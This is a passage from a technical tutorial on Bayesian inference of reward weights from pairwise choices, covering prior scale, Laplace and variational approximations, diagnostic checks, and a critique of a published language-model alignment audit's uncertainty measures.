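2. Draw many sets of weights from the prior.
3. Compute the choice probability for every pair under every draw.
4. Ask whether the spread of these probabilities is believable, and change σ₀ if it isn't.

A Gaussian prior allows a shortcut for a single pair, because the log-odds αθᵀΔφ are then Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation ασ₀|Δφ|, where |Δφ| is the length of the feature difference. The table shows what different values of this standard deviation imply.

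| Prior standard deviation of the log-odds | One option chosen over 99% of the time | Choice probability between 25% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost never | 97% |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 54% |
| 1.8 | 1.1% | 46% |
| 5 | 36% | 17% |
| 64 | 94% | 1.4% |

A wide prior on the weights therefore implies confidence about behaviour, because it concentrates the probabilities near 0 and 1. Newman, Villa and King (2025) call this a "bathtub prior" in *Logistic regression models*. A standard deviation of about 1.8 spreads the probabilities roughly evenly between 0 and 1.

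The number of features matters as much as σ₀. In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) simulated sets of 100 yes-or-no outcomes with an N(0, 1) prior on every weight. The share of positive outcomes varied widely from one set to another with two features, but was usually close to 0 or 1 with fifteen.

### An example with 2,048 features

Suppose an auditor uses 2,048 standardised features and compares two completions whose features are independent. Each feature has variance 1 in each completion, so each entry of the difference Δφ has variance 2. The expected squared length of Δφ is 2 × 2,048 = 4,096, so its length is about 64. With σ₀ = α = 1, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 64, and the prior implies near-certain choices in about 94% of pairs. This is a strong assumption about a model whose preferences the auditor doesn't yet know, although it might describe a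 strict filter.

To bring the standard deviation down to 1.5, the auditor needs σ₀ = 1.5/64, or about 0.023. Newman and colleagues' formula for p standardised features sets the prior variance to π²/(3(p + 1)), which gives σ₀ ≈ 0.040. The formula is for features with variance 1. The feature differences have variance 2, and correcting for that lowers σ₀ to 0.028. The result is still above 0.023 because they aim for a standard deviation of 1.8 instead of 1.5. Choices depend only on αθ, so an auditor who fixes α at 5 should divide σ₀ by 5.

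Two completions of the same prompt usually resemble each other. If each feature has a correlation of ρ between the two completions, the variance of the difference falls to 2(1 − ρ), and the length to 64√(1 − ρ):

| Correlation between completions | Length of Δφ | Near-certain choices if σ₀ = 1 | σ₀ for a standard deviation of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 94% | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 92% | 0.033 |
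| 0.9 | 20 | 82% | 0.074 |
| 0.99 | 6.4 | 47% | 0.23 |

σ₀ = 1 is not a mild assumption even when the completions are very similar. Correlations among the features of a single completion, by contrast, leave the average squared length at 4,096 but make the squared length vary more between pairs. In the extreme case where all 2,048 features are copies of one Gaussian feature, a tenth of pairs would have a length below 8 and another tenth a length above 105. It is therefore better to compute the lengths from the actual pairs than to rely on the formula.

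Replacing the Gaussian with a uniform prior doesn't help. With 2,048 independent weights, each uniform between −1 and 1, the log-odds for the independent completions would have a standard deviation of 37, and about 90% of choices would be near-certain. This prior is therefore informative about choices, although *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) classes uniform priors as uninformative and Gaussian ones as informative.

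A small σ₀ also has a drawback. If one standardised feature has a weight of 1 and the rest have none, that weight lies 43 prior standard deviations from zero when σ₀ is 0.023. The prior favours preferences spread thinly over many features and strongly penalises putting all the weight on one. No value of σ₀ fixes this, but a prior with a separate learned scale for each feature can.

### Four ways to choose σ₀

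The predictive check needs no observed choices, so it works with small datasets, but someone has to decide what is believable. *Statistical Reasoning* (2018) proposes making that judgement more concrete by setting bounds on the probability in particular cases. If an auditor is 99% sure that the choice probability for a certain pair lies between 5% and 95%, the log-odds should have a standard deviation of 1.14. Dividing this by α|Δφ| gives σ₀.

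The default prior that Gelman and colleagues proposed in 2008 is also based on a judgement about outcomes. They argue that a typical change in one input rarely shifts the log-odds by as much as 5, which would take a probability from 0.01 to 0.50. Their prior on each weight is a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 2.5, which has much longer tails than a Gaussian. The scale doesn't shrink as the number of features grows, so it would be a poor choice for 2,048 features.

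A second method is to choose σ₀ by held-out likelihood. The analyst fits the model with several values and picks the one that gives the highest probability to comparisons left out of the fit. This is a good way to tune predictions, but if no comparison varies gravel, the held-out comparisons can't show how wide the prior on gravel should be. The analyst then applies a value chosen for the determined directions to the undetermined ones.

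The third method maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability of all the observed choices averaged over the prior:

p(D | σ₀) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ | σ₀) dθ

Maximising the marginal likelihood needs no held-out data and often penalises priors that are too wide as well as too narrow. It fails for the cyclist who took the shaded, quiet route 20 times out of 20, because the marginal likelihood keeps rising towards 0.5 as σ₀ grows. It is about 0.000002 when σ₀ is 0.1, 0.024 when it is 1 and 0.40 when it is 10. Held-out likelihood has no finite optimum here either, because the predicted probability of a left-out choice approaches 1 as σ₀ grows. The predictive check does give a usable value. The length of Δφ is √2, so a standard deviation of 1.5 for the reward difference requires σ₀ to be about 1.06.

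*Bayesian workflow* describes this third approach as replacing a prior with a single point chosen from the data. It therefore ignores uncertainty about σ₀. The fourth approach, a second-level prior, keeps that uncertainty by giving σ₀ its own probability distribution and updating that distribution along with the weights.

Suppose σ₀ is equally likely to be 1 or 10. The cyclist's 20 choices raise the probability that σ₀ is 10 to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.024), or 94%. The standard deviation of the weight on gravel then rises from 7.1 to 9.7, though she never faced a choice involving gravel. This is reasonable if her weights share a typical size, since her strong preference for shaded, quiet routes suggests that the size is large. But an undetermined direction no longer keeps its original prior, which makes ambiguity harder to spot. With so few determined directions, the result also depends heavily on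 the second-level prior over σ₀.

The predictive check seems the best starting point for an audit with many undetermined directions. Held-out likelihood can then show whether the chosen σ₀ leads to poor predictions.

### Refit with a narrower and a wider prior

Whichever method supplies σ₀, the analyst should refit the model with a tenth of that value and with ten times that value. For the cyclist, with α = 1, the results are:

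| Conclusion | σ₀ = 0.1 | σ₀ = 1 | σ₀ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable weight on shade | 0.09 | 1.32 | 3.22 |
| Predicted probability of the same choice, at the most probable weights | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.998 |
| Probability that she likes the combination of shade and quiet | 91% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Most probable weight on gravel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the weight on gravel | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

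Changing σ₀ changes the strength of her preference but not its direction. Comparing the most probable weights doesn't reveal the ambiguity, because the prior sets gravel to zero and splits the weight equally between shade and quiet at every σ₀. Only the standard deviation for gravel reveals it, by growing in proportion to σ₀.

Expressing the prior as a number of observations makes its strength easier to judge. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance* (2014) does this for a lupus study with 55 data points, where a Cauchy prior with scale 2.5 contained as much information as about two to six of them. For the combination of shade and quiet, the Gaussian prior with σ₀ = 1 contains as much information as two evenly balanced choices by the cyclist. With σ₀ = 0.1, it contains as much as 200 such choices, ten times the number she made, so the weak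 prediction in the first column is to be expected.

Changing σ₀ by a factor of ten in each direction is a severe test. In the example with 2,048 features, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 1.5. Dividing σ₀ by ten lowers it to 0.15, so nearly every choice is close to a coin toss, and multiplying σ₀ by ten raises it to 15, so three quarters of choices are near-certain. A conclusion that holds across this range is robust to the prior's scale. If a conclusion fails somewhere in the range, it may still hold for every plausible σ₀, so it is worth refitting at half and twice the original value before abandoning it.

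Kallioinen and colleagues offer a test for small changes to the prior that takes less computation than refitting. They raise the prior density to a power k close to 1, which multiplies a Gaussian's standard deviation by 1/√k, and reweight the existing posterior samples. They do the same with the likelihood. If the posterior for a quantity responds to both changes, the prior and the data may disagree. If it responds to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data contain little information about that quantity. They caution against adjusting a prior repeatedly until the test no longer flags a problem. An analyst who finds that a conclusion depends on σ₀ should report the range of σ₀ values for which it holds.

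## Compute the posterior and check what the data contributed

Once the analyst has a prior and its scale, Bayes' rule gives the posterior up to the constant p(D), which has no simple formula under the Bradley–Terry model. Analysts therefore either sample from the posterior, which doesn't require the constant, or approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian.

Suppose the cyclist is less consistent than before and takes the shaded, quiet route 16 times out of 20, with σ₀ = α = 1. Her choices still depend only on θ₁ + θ₂, so we can compute the posterior of this sum almost exactly by numerical integration. Its mean is 1.27 and its variance is 0.26. But direct integration is impossible with 2,048 features.

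### Markov chain sampling

A Markov chain sampler moves at random through the space of rewards, spending time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. PolicyWalk, the algorithm that Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, does this on a grid of reward vectors:

1. Start at a random grid point and compute an optimal policy for that reward.
2. Pick a neighbouring grid point at random as the proposal.
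3. Compute the current policy's Q-values under the proposed reward. If some action is now better than the one the policy takes, update the policy. This usually takes little work, because neighbouring rewards tend to have similar optimal policies.
4. Divide the posterior density at the proposal by the density at the current point. Move if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
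5. Return to step 2, and eventually average the points visited.

The unknown constant cancels in step 4. A proposal to move the cyclist's sampler from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1) changes only the weight on gravel. The likelihood stays the same and the prior density is multiplied by exp(−½), so the sampler accepts the move with probability 0.61. Her choices have no effect on such moves, so the samples of the gravel weight reproduce the prior.

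Ramachandran and Amir proved that the Markov chain converges quickly for a uniform prior over a narrow range of rewards, but their proof doesn't cover a Gaussian prior. With a Gaussian prior, the analyst should start several chains from very different reward weights and check that they converge to the same distribution.

Planning is the main cost when choices have long-term consequences. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of it by reversing the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and derives the reward from them:

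R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s′, a′)]

In the two-state world, for example, staying in B has a Q-value of 10, so its reward is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. The Q-values give the likelihood directly, and the derived rewards give the prior density, after a correction for the change of variables. The calculation is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use gradients to propose distant points that still have high posterior probability.

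### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. For pairwise choices, it takes three steps:

1. Find the most probable weights, which are the ridge estimate.
2. Compute the curvature of the negative log-posterior at that point, which is the prior's precision (inverse variance) plus the information matrix: S⁻¹ = I/σ₀² + α² Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΔφᵢΔφᵢᵀ.
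3. Invert the result to get the covariance matrix S.

For the cyclist, let p be the modelled probability of the shaded, quiet route. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ₁ = θ₂ = 16 − 20p and θ₃ = 0. The solution has θ₁ + θ₂ = 1.21 and p = 0.77. Each choice contributes 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177 to the information, for a total of 3.54, so the part of S⁻¹ for shade and quiet is

[[4.54, 3.54], [3.54, 4.54]]

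Its eigenvalues are 8.09, along the sum of the two weights, and 1, along their difference. Dividing 2 by each eigenvalue gives the variances of the sum and the difference:

| Quantity | Prior variance | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ + θ₂ (shade plus quiet) | 2 | 0.25 |
| θ₁ − θ₂ (shade minus quiet) | 2 | 2 |
| θ₃ (gravel) | 1 | 1 |

The log-determinant of the covariance, a measure of the posterior's volume, falls from 0 to −log 8.09 = −2.09. The whole reduction comes from the one combination of weights that affects her choices.

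The Laplace approximation is good here, with a mean of 1.21 and a variance of 0.25, compared with the exact values of 1.27 and 0.26. With σ₀ = 10, it is much worse for the cyclist who took the same route all 20 times. The exact posterior for θ₁ + θ₂ rises steeply and has a long right tail, with a mean of about 13.6. The approximation is centred on the peak at 6.4 and gives an 11% probability that she dislikes the combination of shade and quiet, while the exact posterior probability is less than one in a million.

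In a decision process, finding the posterior's peak also requires planning. Choi and Kim climb the gradient of the posterior and store each optimal policy with the set of rewards for which it is optimal. They plan again only when the search reaches rewards outside all the stored sets.

### A test on language-model rewards

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares this approximation with other ways of measuring uncertainty in reward models. Its Bayesian version trains one linear layer on a language model's frozen embeddings, with prior N(0, λ⁻¹I) and a Laplace posterior. The alternatives include an ensemble of 20 small neural networks on the same kind of embeddings and an ensemble of eight fine-tuned adapters. Both ensembles measure uncertainty by how much their members disagree. The researchers trained on three datasets, each with between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested on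 RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses.

They chose λ from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 by performance on held-out comparisons. They first excluded settings whose calibration error was too high, then ranked the rest by a score that favours confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The selected λ ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, depending on the language model.

The Bayesian layer had the highest score in most settings but did worse than the small networks on UltraFeedback, the dataset used for tuning. *RewardUQ* shows accuracy in charts, not tables. The starting model mattered a great deal, and methods with frozen embeddings did much better when the language model had already been fine-tuned to predict preferences.

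The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was generally below 0.1 for every method. The error in the upper and lower bounds on these probabilities was below 0.01 for the two models examined most closely and typically below 0.04 overall. The bound error is a weak test because it counts only observed frequencies that fall outside the bounds, so an interval from 0 to 1 would score perfectly.

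The Bayesian layer's covariance is hard to interpret because the researchers drop the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) from the information matrix to save computation. The covariance therefore depends on which responses people compared, but not on which ones they preferred. Dropping the factor also overstates the information at least fourfold, since the factor is never above 0.25. For the cyclist, the variance of θ₁ + θ₂ would be 2/41, about 0.05, whichever routes she took.

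The formulas also use λ inconsistently, because the fit averages the loss over the comparisons while the covariance sums over them. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the estimated weights correspond to a prior with σ₀ = 0.04, but the covariance corresponds to σ₀ = 10. Good calibration on RewardBench therefore doesn't show that either prior was a reasonable belief about the weights.

### Variational inference

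Variational inference turns the calculation into an optimisation problem. As *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) describes it, the analyst fixes a family of distributions and finds the member q with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior. This divergence is the average of log(q/posterior) under q. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it is large when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none.

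If the family contains every Gaussian, the best one satisfies two conditions, which *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) derives:

E_q[∇ log p(θ | D)] = 0

S⁻¹ = E_q[−∇² log p(θ | D)]

Here ∇ is the vector of first derivatives and ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives. The Laplace approximation imposes the same conditions only at the peak, so *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) calls it local and the variational approximation global. For the cyclist, the best Gaussian gives θ₁ + θ₂ a mean of 1.27 and a variance of 0.26, which match the exact values to two decimal places.

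The two conditions hold only once the optimisation has finished. According to *The computational asymptotics of Gaussian variational inference and the Laplace approximation* (2021), the optimisation problem is generally nonconvex, and standard iterative methods may not reach the optimum. The Bradley–Terry model with a Gaussian prior and a known α is easier because its log-posterior has a single peak, but stopping the optimisation too early can still produce almost any variance.

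A recent method applies this approach to long sequences of decisions. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to output a joint Gaussian distribution over Q-values, including their covariances. They then:

1. derive an approximate Gaussian distribution over rewards, using the same reversed equation as ValueWalk;
2. compute the probability of the expert's actions, averaged over the uncertain Q-values;
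3. adjust the network to raise that probability while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior.

The new method was tested on 100 small gridworlds with five short demonstrations each, using ValueWalk's samples as the reference. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 89% for ValueWalk. The intervals from AVRIL, an earlier variational method, contained it only 52% of the time, because AVRIL keeps a single estimate of the Q-values and so leaves out much of the uncertainty.

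Coverage alone doesn't show that a method has learned anything. If the true rewards are drawn from the prior, the prior's own 90% intervals also contain them 90% of the time. The policies are better evidence of learning. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100, policies derived from the new method's mean reward scored 71, compared with 75 for ValueWalk and −22 for AVRIL.

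### False precision from the mean-field approximation

A full covariance matrix for 2,048 weights has about 2.1 million distinct entries. The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so it stores only 2,048 variances. If the posterior is Gaussian, the best mean-field variance for each weight is 1 divided by the matching diagonal entry of S⁻¹.

Applied to the cyclist's Laplace posterior, this gives shade and quiet a variance of 1/4.54 = 0.22 each. Because the approximation treats them as independent, their sum and their difference both have variance 0.44:

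| Quantity | Full covariance | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of θ₁ + θ₂ | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Variance of θ₁ − θ₂ | 2 | 0.44 |
| Variance of θ₃ | 1 | 1 |
| Log-determinant | −2.09 | −3.03 |

The mean-field variance of θ₁ − θ₂ is 78% lower than the prior variance, although the choices contain no evidence about this difference. An analyst using this result would conclude that the cyclist probably likes shade and quiet about equally. The variance for gravel is correct only because that undetermined direction involves a single weight.

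In *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, Margossian and Saul (2023) prove that a mean-field approximation to a correlated Gaussian always understates the log-determinant. It also understates the variance of at least one weight and never overstates any. They show that the log-determinant can be nearly correct even when the variances are far too small. If every pair of weights has a correlation of 0.9, the error in the log-determinant per weight approaches zero as the number of weights grows, but the approximate variance of each weight is only about a tenth of the true variance.

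But the mean-field approximation overstates the variance of θ₁ + θ₂, giving 0.44 instead of 0.25. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is typical of linear regression with an isotropic Gaussian prior. Averaged over inputs like the training data, the mean-field approximation never understates the variance of predictions. The paper illustrates the problem with two features that are always equal, as shade and quiet are for the cyclist. It also proves that the ratios of mean-field to true variance along the eigenvectors of the true covariance always average 1. For the cyclist, the ratios are 1.78, 0.22 and 1.

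With many features, the mean-field approximation can miss nearly all the information in the data. Suppose 100 features differ equally between the two routes and together give Δφ the same length as before. With the full covariance, the data still reduce the prior variance of the difference in reward by 88%, but with the mean-field approximation the reduction is only 7%, because each feature alone carries little information.

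Linear rewards rarely require this compromise. With 500 comparisons and 2,048 weights, standard matrix identities let us compute the full Laplace covariance by inverting a 500 × 500 matrix.

### Random choices also narrow the posterior

Even a correct covariance can mislead an analyst who takes a narrower posterior as a sign that the expert has clear preferences. Suppose another cyclist tosses a coin each morning and takes the shaded, quiet route 10 times out of 20. The table compares the Laplace posteriors for the coin-tosser, the cyclist who chose that route 16 times and the one who chose it every time:

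| Times she took the shaded, quiet route | Estimate of θ₁ + θ₂ | Variance of θ₁ + θ₂ | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0 | 0.18 | −2.40 |
| 16 of 20 | 1.21 | 0.25 | −2.09 |
| 20 of 20 | 2.65 | 0.58 | −1.24 |

The posterior over reward weights is narrowest for the agent that chooses by coin toss. The curvature of the log-likelihood depends on the choices only through the fitted probabilities. Each choice with fitted probability p adds curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5.

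This inference is valid if α is 1. Someone who chooses that sharply and still splits her choices evenly must be nearly indifferent, so θ₁ + θ₂ must be close to zero. But someone who chooses by tossing a coin has an α of 0, and her choices provide no information about her preferences. The width of the posterior can't distinguish the two cases, because the analyst assumed the value of α.

The same thing can happen with other priors. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a model to estimate a preference probability from N example comparisons, and to give a number expressing its confidence. They prove that, for any single prediction, the loss is smallest when this number equals a constant from the prior plus N/λ, where λ is a setting of the training loss. With a uniform prior and λ = 1, the optimal number for 16 examples is 18,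 whether or not the examples agree with one another. A trained network may depart from this optimum.

### Why the posterior cannot widen

With a Gaussian prior and a known α, pairwise choices can never make the posterior wider than the prior in any direction. To prove this, let H(θ) be the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-posterior. For any direction v of length 1,

vᵀH(θ)v = 1/σ₀² + α² Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(Δφᵢᵀv)² ≥ 1/σ₀²

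The sum can't be negative, whichever options the expert chose. The inequality holds at every θ, so it applies to all three versions of the posterior:

- **The Laplace approximation** has S⁻¹ = H at the peak. No variance can therefore exceed σ₀².
- **The best Gaussian approximation** minimises E_q[−log p(θ | D)] − ½ log det S. The derivative of the first term with respect to S is ½E_q[H], by an identity that *Fixed-Form Variational Posterior Approximation through Stochastic Linear Regression* (2012) attributes to Minka and to Opper and Archambeau. The derivative of ½ log det S is ½S⁻¹. Setting the total to zero gives S⁻¹ = E_q[H], and an average of matrices that all satisfy the inequality satisfies it too. The same argument applied to each diagonal entry covers the mean-field approximation.
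- **The exact posterior** requires the Brascamp–Lieb inequality, which says that the variance of a function f is at most E[∇fᵀH⁻¹∇f]. *Fast Score-Based Sampling via Log-Concave Reductions* (2025) applies it to f = vᵀθ, whose gradient is v. The variance of vᵀθ is then at most E[vᵀH⁻¹v], which is at most σ₀².

The log-determinant therefore can't rise above its prior value, and it falls whenever at least one comparison has a nonzero Δφ. Random answers would also lower it, so a fall shows only that the analyst added comparisons.

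*Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (2024) notes that this proof doesn't apply directly to a uniform prior. The proof also fails if α is unknown. When α is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the posterior over θ₁ + θ₂ for the cyclist who always took the shaded, quiet route has peaks at 2.65 and −2.65, so its variance rises from 2 to at least 7. The proof may also fail in a decision process, where Q-values come from a maximum over policies, which may make the log-likelihood convex in places.

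The guarantee compares the posterior with the original Gaussian prior, so new data can still widen a posterior that is no longer Gaussian. *Optimal Covariance Inflation under Gaussian Tilts* (2026) studies the size of this effect. Suppose a single weight has prior N(0, 1), and one choice with Δφ = 100 all but rules out negative values. The posterior is roughly the positive half of a bell curve, with variance 0.36. If the expert then makes 400 choices with Δφ = 0.01, always taking the option with more of the feature, the posterior shifts away from the cutoff at zero and its variance rises to about 0.88, still below the prior variance of 1.

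### Checks to run

The posterior narrows no matter what the expert does, so an analyst needs other evidence that the choices reveal preferences. Four checks cover the problems described above.

1. **Compare posterior and prior variance along each eigenvector of the information matrix.** With a Laplace posterior, the ratio is 1/(1 + σ₀²λ), where λ is the eigenvalue, so it is near 1 for any combination that is almost undetermined. The log-determinant hides this detail. A value of −2.09 could also mean that all three of the cyclist's variances had halved.
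2. **Refit the model to shuffled labels.** Swap the chosen and rejected options in each comparison with probability one half, and repeat many times. Any narrowing that also appears in these fits isn't evidence of preferences. Merely rearranging the recorded answers can fail, because the cyclist's 20 comparisons are identical and any rearrangement leaves the count at 16.
3. **Predict held-out choices.** Compare the average negative log-probability of choices left out of the fit with 0.693, the score for always predicting 50%.
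4. **Fit a full covariance on a subset of the features.** Fit the mean-field approximation to the same subset and compare the variances along the eigenvectors. Keep strongly correlated features together, since the mean-field errors come from their correlations.

For the cyclist and the coin-tosser, the first three checks give:

| Check | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio along shade plus quiet | 0.12 | 0.09 |
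| Variance ratio in the two undetermined directions | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that shuffled labels give a split at least this uneven | 1.2% | 100% |
| Average negative log-probability of new choices with the same split | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The variance ratios make the coin-tosser look slightly better understood than the first cyclist. Only the shuffled labels and the held-out choices show that the first cyclist has a preference and that the coin-tosser has no preference detectable in the data.

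Held-out prediction can also distinguish between methods whose policies perform about equally well. On the video game Pong, the policies that Bajgar and colleagues derived from their variational posterior scored 19.7, and those from a leading method without a posterior scored 20.0. But the average log-probability of held-out expert actions was −2.1 for the variational method and −12.4 for the other, which often gave high probability to actions the expert didn't take. As with the choice of σ₀, though, held-out prediction can't test reward weights along directions in which the held-out choices don't vary.

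Another diagnostic tests the approximation itself. The analyst draws weights from the approximate posterior and divides the true posterior density, up to its constant, by the approximate density at each draw. If a few draws have very large ratios, the approximation is missing part of the posterior. *Yes, but Did It Work?* summarises the tail of these ratios in a number called k̂, where a high value indicates a poor approximation. A low value is less informative, since *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) found that an approximation with a k̂ of 0.40 was less accurate than one with a k̂ of 0.55.

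## Judge a published audit of language models that uses this prior

Bou and colleagues presented *The Alignment Auditor* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It applies the isotropic Gaussian prior to language models that the researchers had trained themselves, so they knew which reward the method should recover.

### How the audit works

The expert is a language model that the researchers made less toxic with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A classifier scores the toxicity of each completion, and the reward is the negative of that score. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the baseline, stops the expert from drifting too far. The audit then has five steps:

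1. Give both models the same prompts and let each write about 20 tokens. Count the expert's completion as chosen and the baseline's as rejected.
2. Average the language model's internal states over each completion and standardise the result. This gives 2,048 features for Llama-3.2-1B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, the sizes that *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists for these models.
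3. Put the prior N(0, σ₀²I) on the weights, use the Bradley–Terry likelihood and fit a mean-field Gaussian posterior.
4. Split the pairs into five equal rounds. Use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next, with 3,000 optimisation steps per round.
5. Test the uncertainty estimates, then retrain the baseline with the inferred reward and compare the result with training on the true one.

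Neither model chooses between two completions in step 1, so a model of pairwise choice may seem out of place. A derivation in Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, a related method for language models, shows why it fits. If the expert π_E has fully optimised a reward R under a penalty of strength β, its probability for a completion o is proportional to π_B(o) exp(R(o)/β), where π_B is the baseline. Suppose we see completions o and o′ and know that each model wrote one of them. The odds that the expert wrote o are

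π_E(o)π_B(o′) / (π_B(o)π_E(o′)) = exp((R(o) − R(o′))/β)

which is the Bradley–Terry model with α = 1/β. An auditor who knows β therefore knows α, provided that training came close to the optimum. The formula also limits what the audit can find. It recovers the reward that turned the baseline into the expert, and any preference that the two models share cancels out.

### Accuracy

The inferred reward ranked the expert's completion above the baseline's in 75.2% of pairs for the 1B model and 77.3% for the 8B model. Random guessing would score 50%, so the reward captures some difference between the expert and the baseline.

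The 75% accuracy is harder to judge because the expert and the baseline often write similar text, and when they do, no reward could reliably distinguish their completions. If R(o) − R(o′) were 1.1β in every pair, even the true reward would be only 75% accurate. The toxicity classifier's accuracy on the same pairs would show how much room for improvement remained.

Bou and colleagues also conclude that larger models allow more faithful recovery of the reward. The gap of 2.1 percentage points between the 1B and 8B models is weak evidence for this because they don't state the number of test pairs. With 1,000 independent test pairs for each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points.

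In the paper's appendix, the median entropy of a pairwise prediction falls from about 0.2 in the first round, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, to nearly zero by the third, so at least half of the predictions are then almost certain. If these figures describe the same pairs as the 75.2% accuracy, the predictions can be well calibrated only if the confident half is nearly always right and the other half is right only about half the time. That is possible, but overconfidence seems more likely. The average log-probability of held-out pairs would help to settle this.

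### What the log-determinants show

The audit's main measure of non-identifiability is the log-determinant of the posterior covariance. For the 1B model it was −196 after one round and −897 after five sequential rounds, at similar accuracy. For the 8B model it was −1,285. Bou and colleagues treat the fall across rounds as direct evidence that ambiguity is shrinking.

The starting point matters, though, and they give no value for σ₀. The prior's own log-determinant is d log σ₀², where d is the number of weights, so it is zero only if σ₀ = 1. Dividing the posterior log-determinant by d and taking the exponential gives the typical variance of a weight (its geometric mean), which we can then compare with σ₀²:

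| Fit | Weights | Log-determinant | Prior variance kept if σ₀ = 1 | Prior variance kept if σ₀ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, toxicity, single round | 2,048 | −196 | 91% | 23% |
| 1B, toxicity, five rounds | 2,048 | −897 | 65% | 16% |
| 8B, toxicity, five rounds | 4,096 | −1,285 | 73% | 18% |
| 1B, helpfulness | 2,048 | −778 | 68% | 17% |
| 8B, helpfulness | 4,096 | −1,184 | 75% | 19% |

The 8B model has the lower log-determinant in both experiments, but a typical weight keeps more of its prior variance than in the 1B model. The total is lower only because the 8B model has twice as many weights. Raw log-determinants therefore aren't comparable between models of different sizes.

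If σ₀ was 1, a typical weight's posterior variance is still about two thirds of its prior variance after all five rounds. The data may be more informative than this suggests, because a mean-field approximation can miss most of the information about combinations of weights.

The figures also give a rough lower bound on σ₀. A fully optimised mean-field posterior can't be wider than its Gaussian prior, so the single-round value of −196 implies that σ₀ was at least 0.95. With thousands of standardised features, a prior that wide makes most choices near-certain before the auditor sees any data, unless α, which Bou and colleagues also don't report, is well below 1 or the paired completions are extremely similar.

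*The Alignment Auditor* treats any expansion of the posterior as a sign of conflicting or uninformative pairs. But every round starts from a Gaussian, so even contradictory pairs narrow the posterior, as the coin-tosser's choices did. The posterior would expand only if the optimisation had gone wrong.

### Why five rounds gave a narrower posterior than one

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or in five. The gap between −196 and −897 must therefore come from the amount of data, the optimisation or the approximation.

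More data could explain nearly all of it if the single round used only a fifth of the pairs. With σ₀ = 1, a log-determinant of −196 means the round raised the typical weight's precision from 1 to 1.10. Five such rounds would raise it to about 1.50, for a log-determinant of about −830.

The number of optimisation steps could explain it almost as well, since the single round had 3,000 steps and the full sequence had 15,000. If 3,000 steps were too few to reach the optimum, and each round moved the variances by about the same proportion, five rounds would give 5 × (−196) = −980.

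The approximation can also produce a gap from identical data. For the cyclist who chose the shaded, quiet route 20 times out of 20, with σ₀ = α = 1, fitting the mean-field Laplace approximation once to all 20 choices gives a log-determinant of −1.61, while fitting it in five rounds of four choices gives −2.05. After the first four choices, the fitted probability of her choice is only 0.81, compared with 0.93 when all 20 are fitted at once. This lower probability makes the early choices count as more informative, and later rounds never revise that estimate.

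A single fit to all the pairs with 15,000 steps would distinguish between these explanations. If it also gave about −900, fitting in a sequence of rounds would reduce ambiguity no more than fitting once. The two reported fits have similar accuracy, which suggests that the extra narrowing did little to improve prediction.

The mutual information, which measures how much rewards sampled from the posterior disagree about a prediction, fell from 0.127 to 0.068. Mutual information is more relevant than the log-determinant because it concerns predictions rather than separate weights. But it also falls when the average reward difference grows, since the sampled rewards then agree on a near-certain prediction, so it needs the same check against held-out pairs.

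### Uncertainty and distance from the training data

Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the inferred reward and a text's distance from the training data. They conclude that the model "is aware of its own uncertainty" and reliably flags unfamiliar inputs.

A correlation this high is nearly unavoidable with their prior. Under a mean-field posterior, the variance of a completion's reward is

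s₁φ₁² + s₂φ₂² + …

where sᵢ is the posterior variance of weight i. If every weight keeps about 65% of a prior variance of 1, the sum is 0.65|φ|². Standardising has put the average training text at the origin, so |φ| is simply the distance from that average. For example, a text with features (3, 4) has a reward variance of 16.3, and one with features (0.6, 0.8) has 0.65, whatever the expert prefers. The paper uses the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for correlations between features, so the match needn't be exact.

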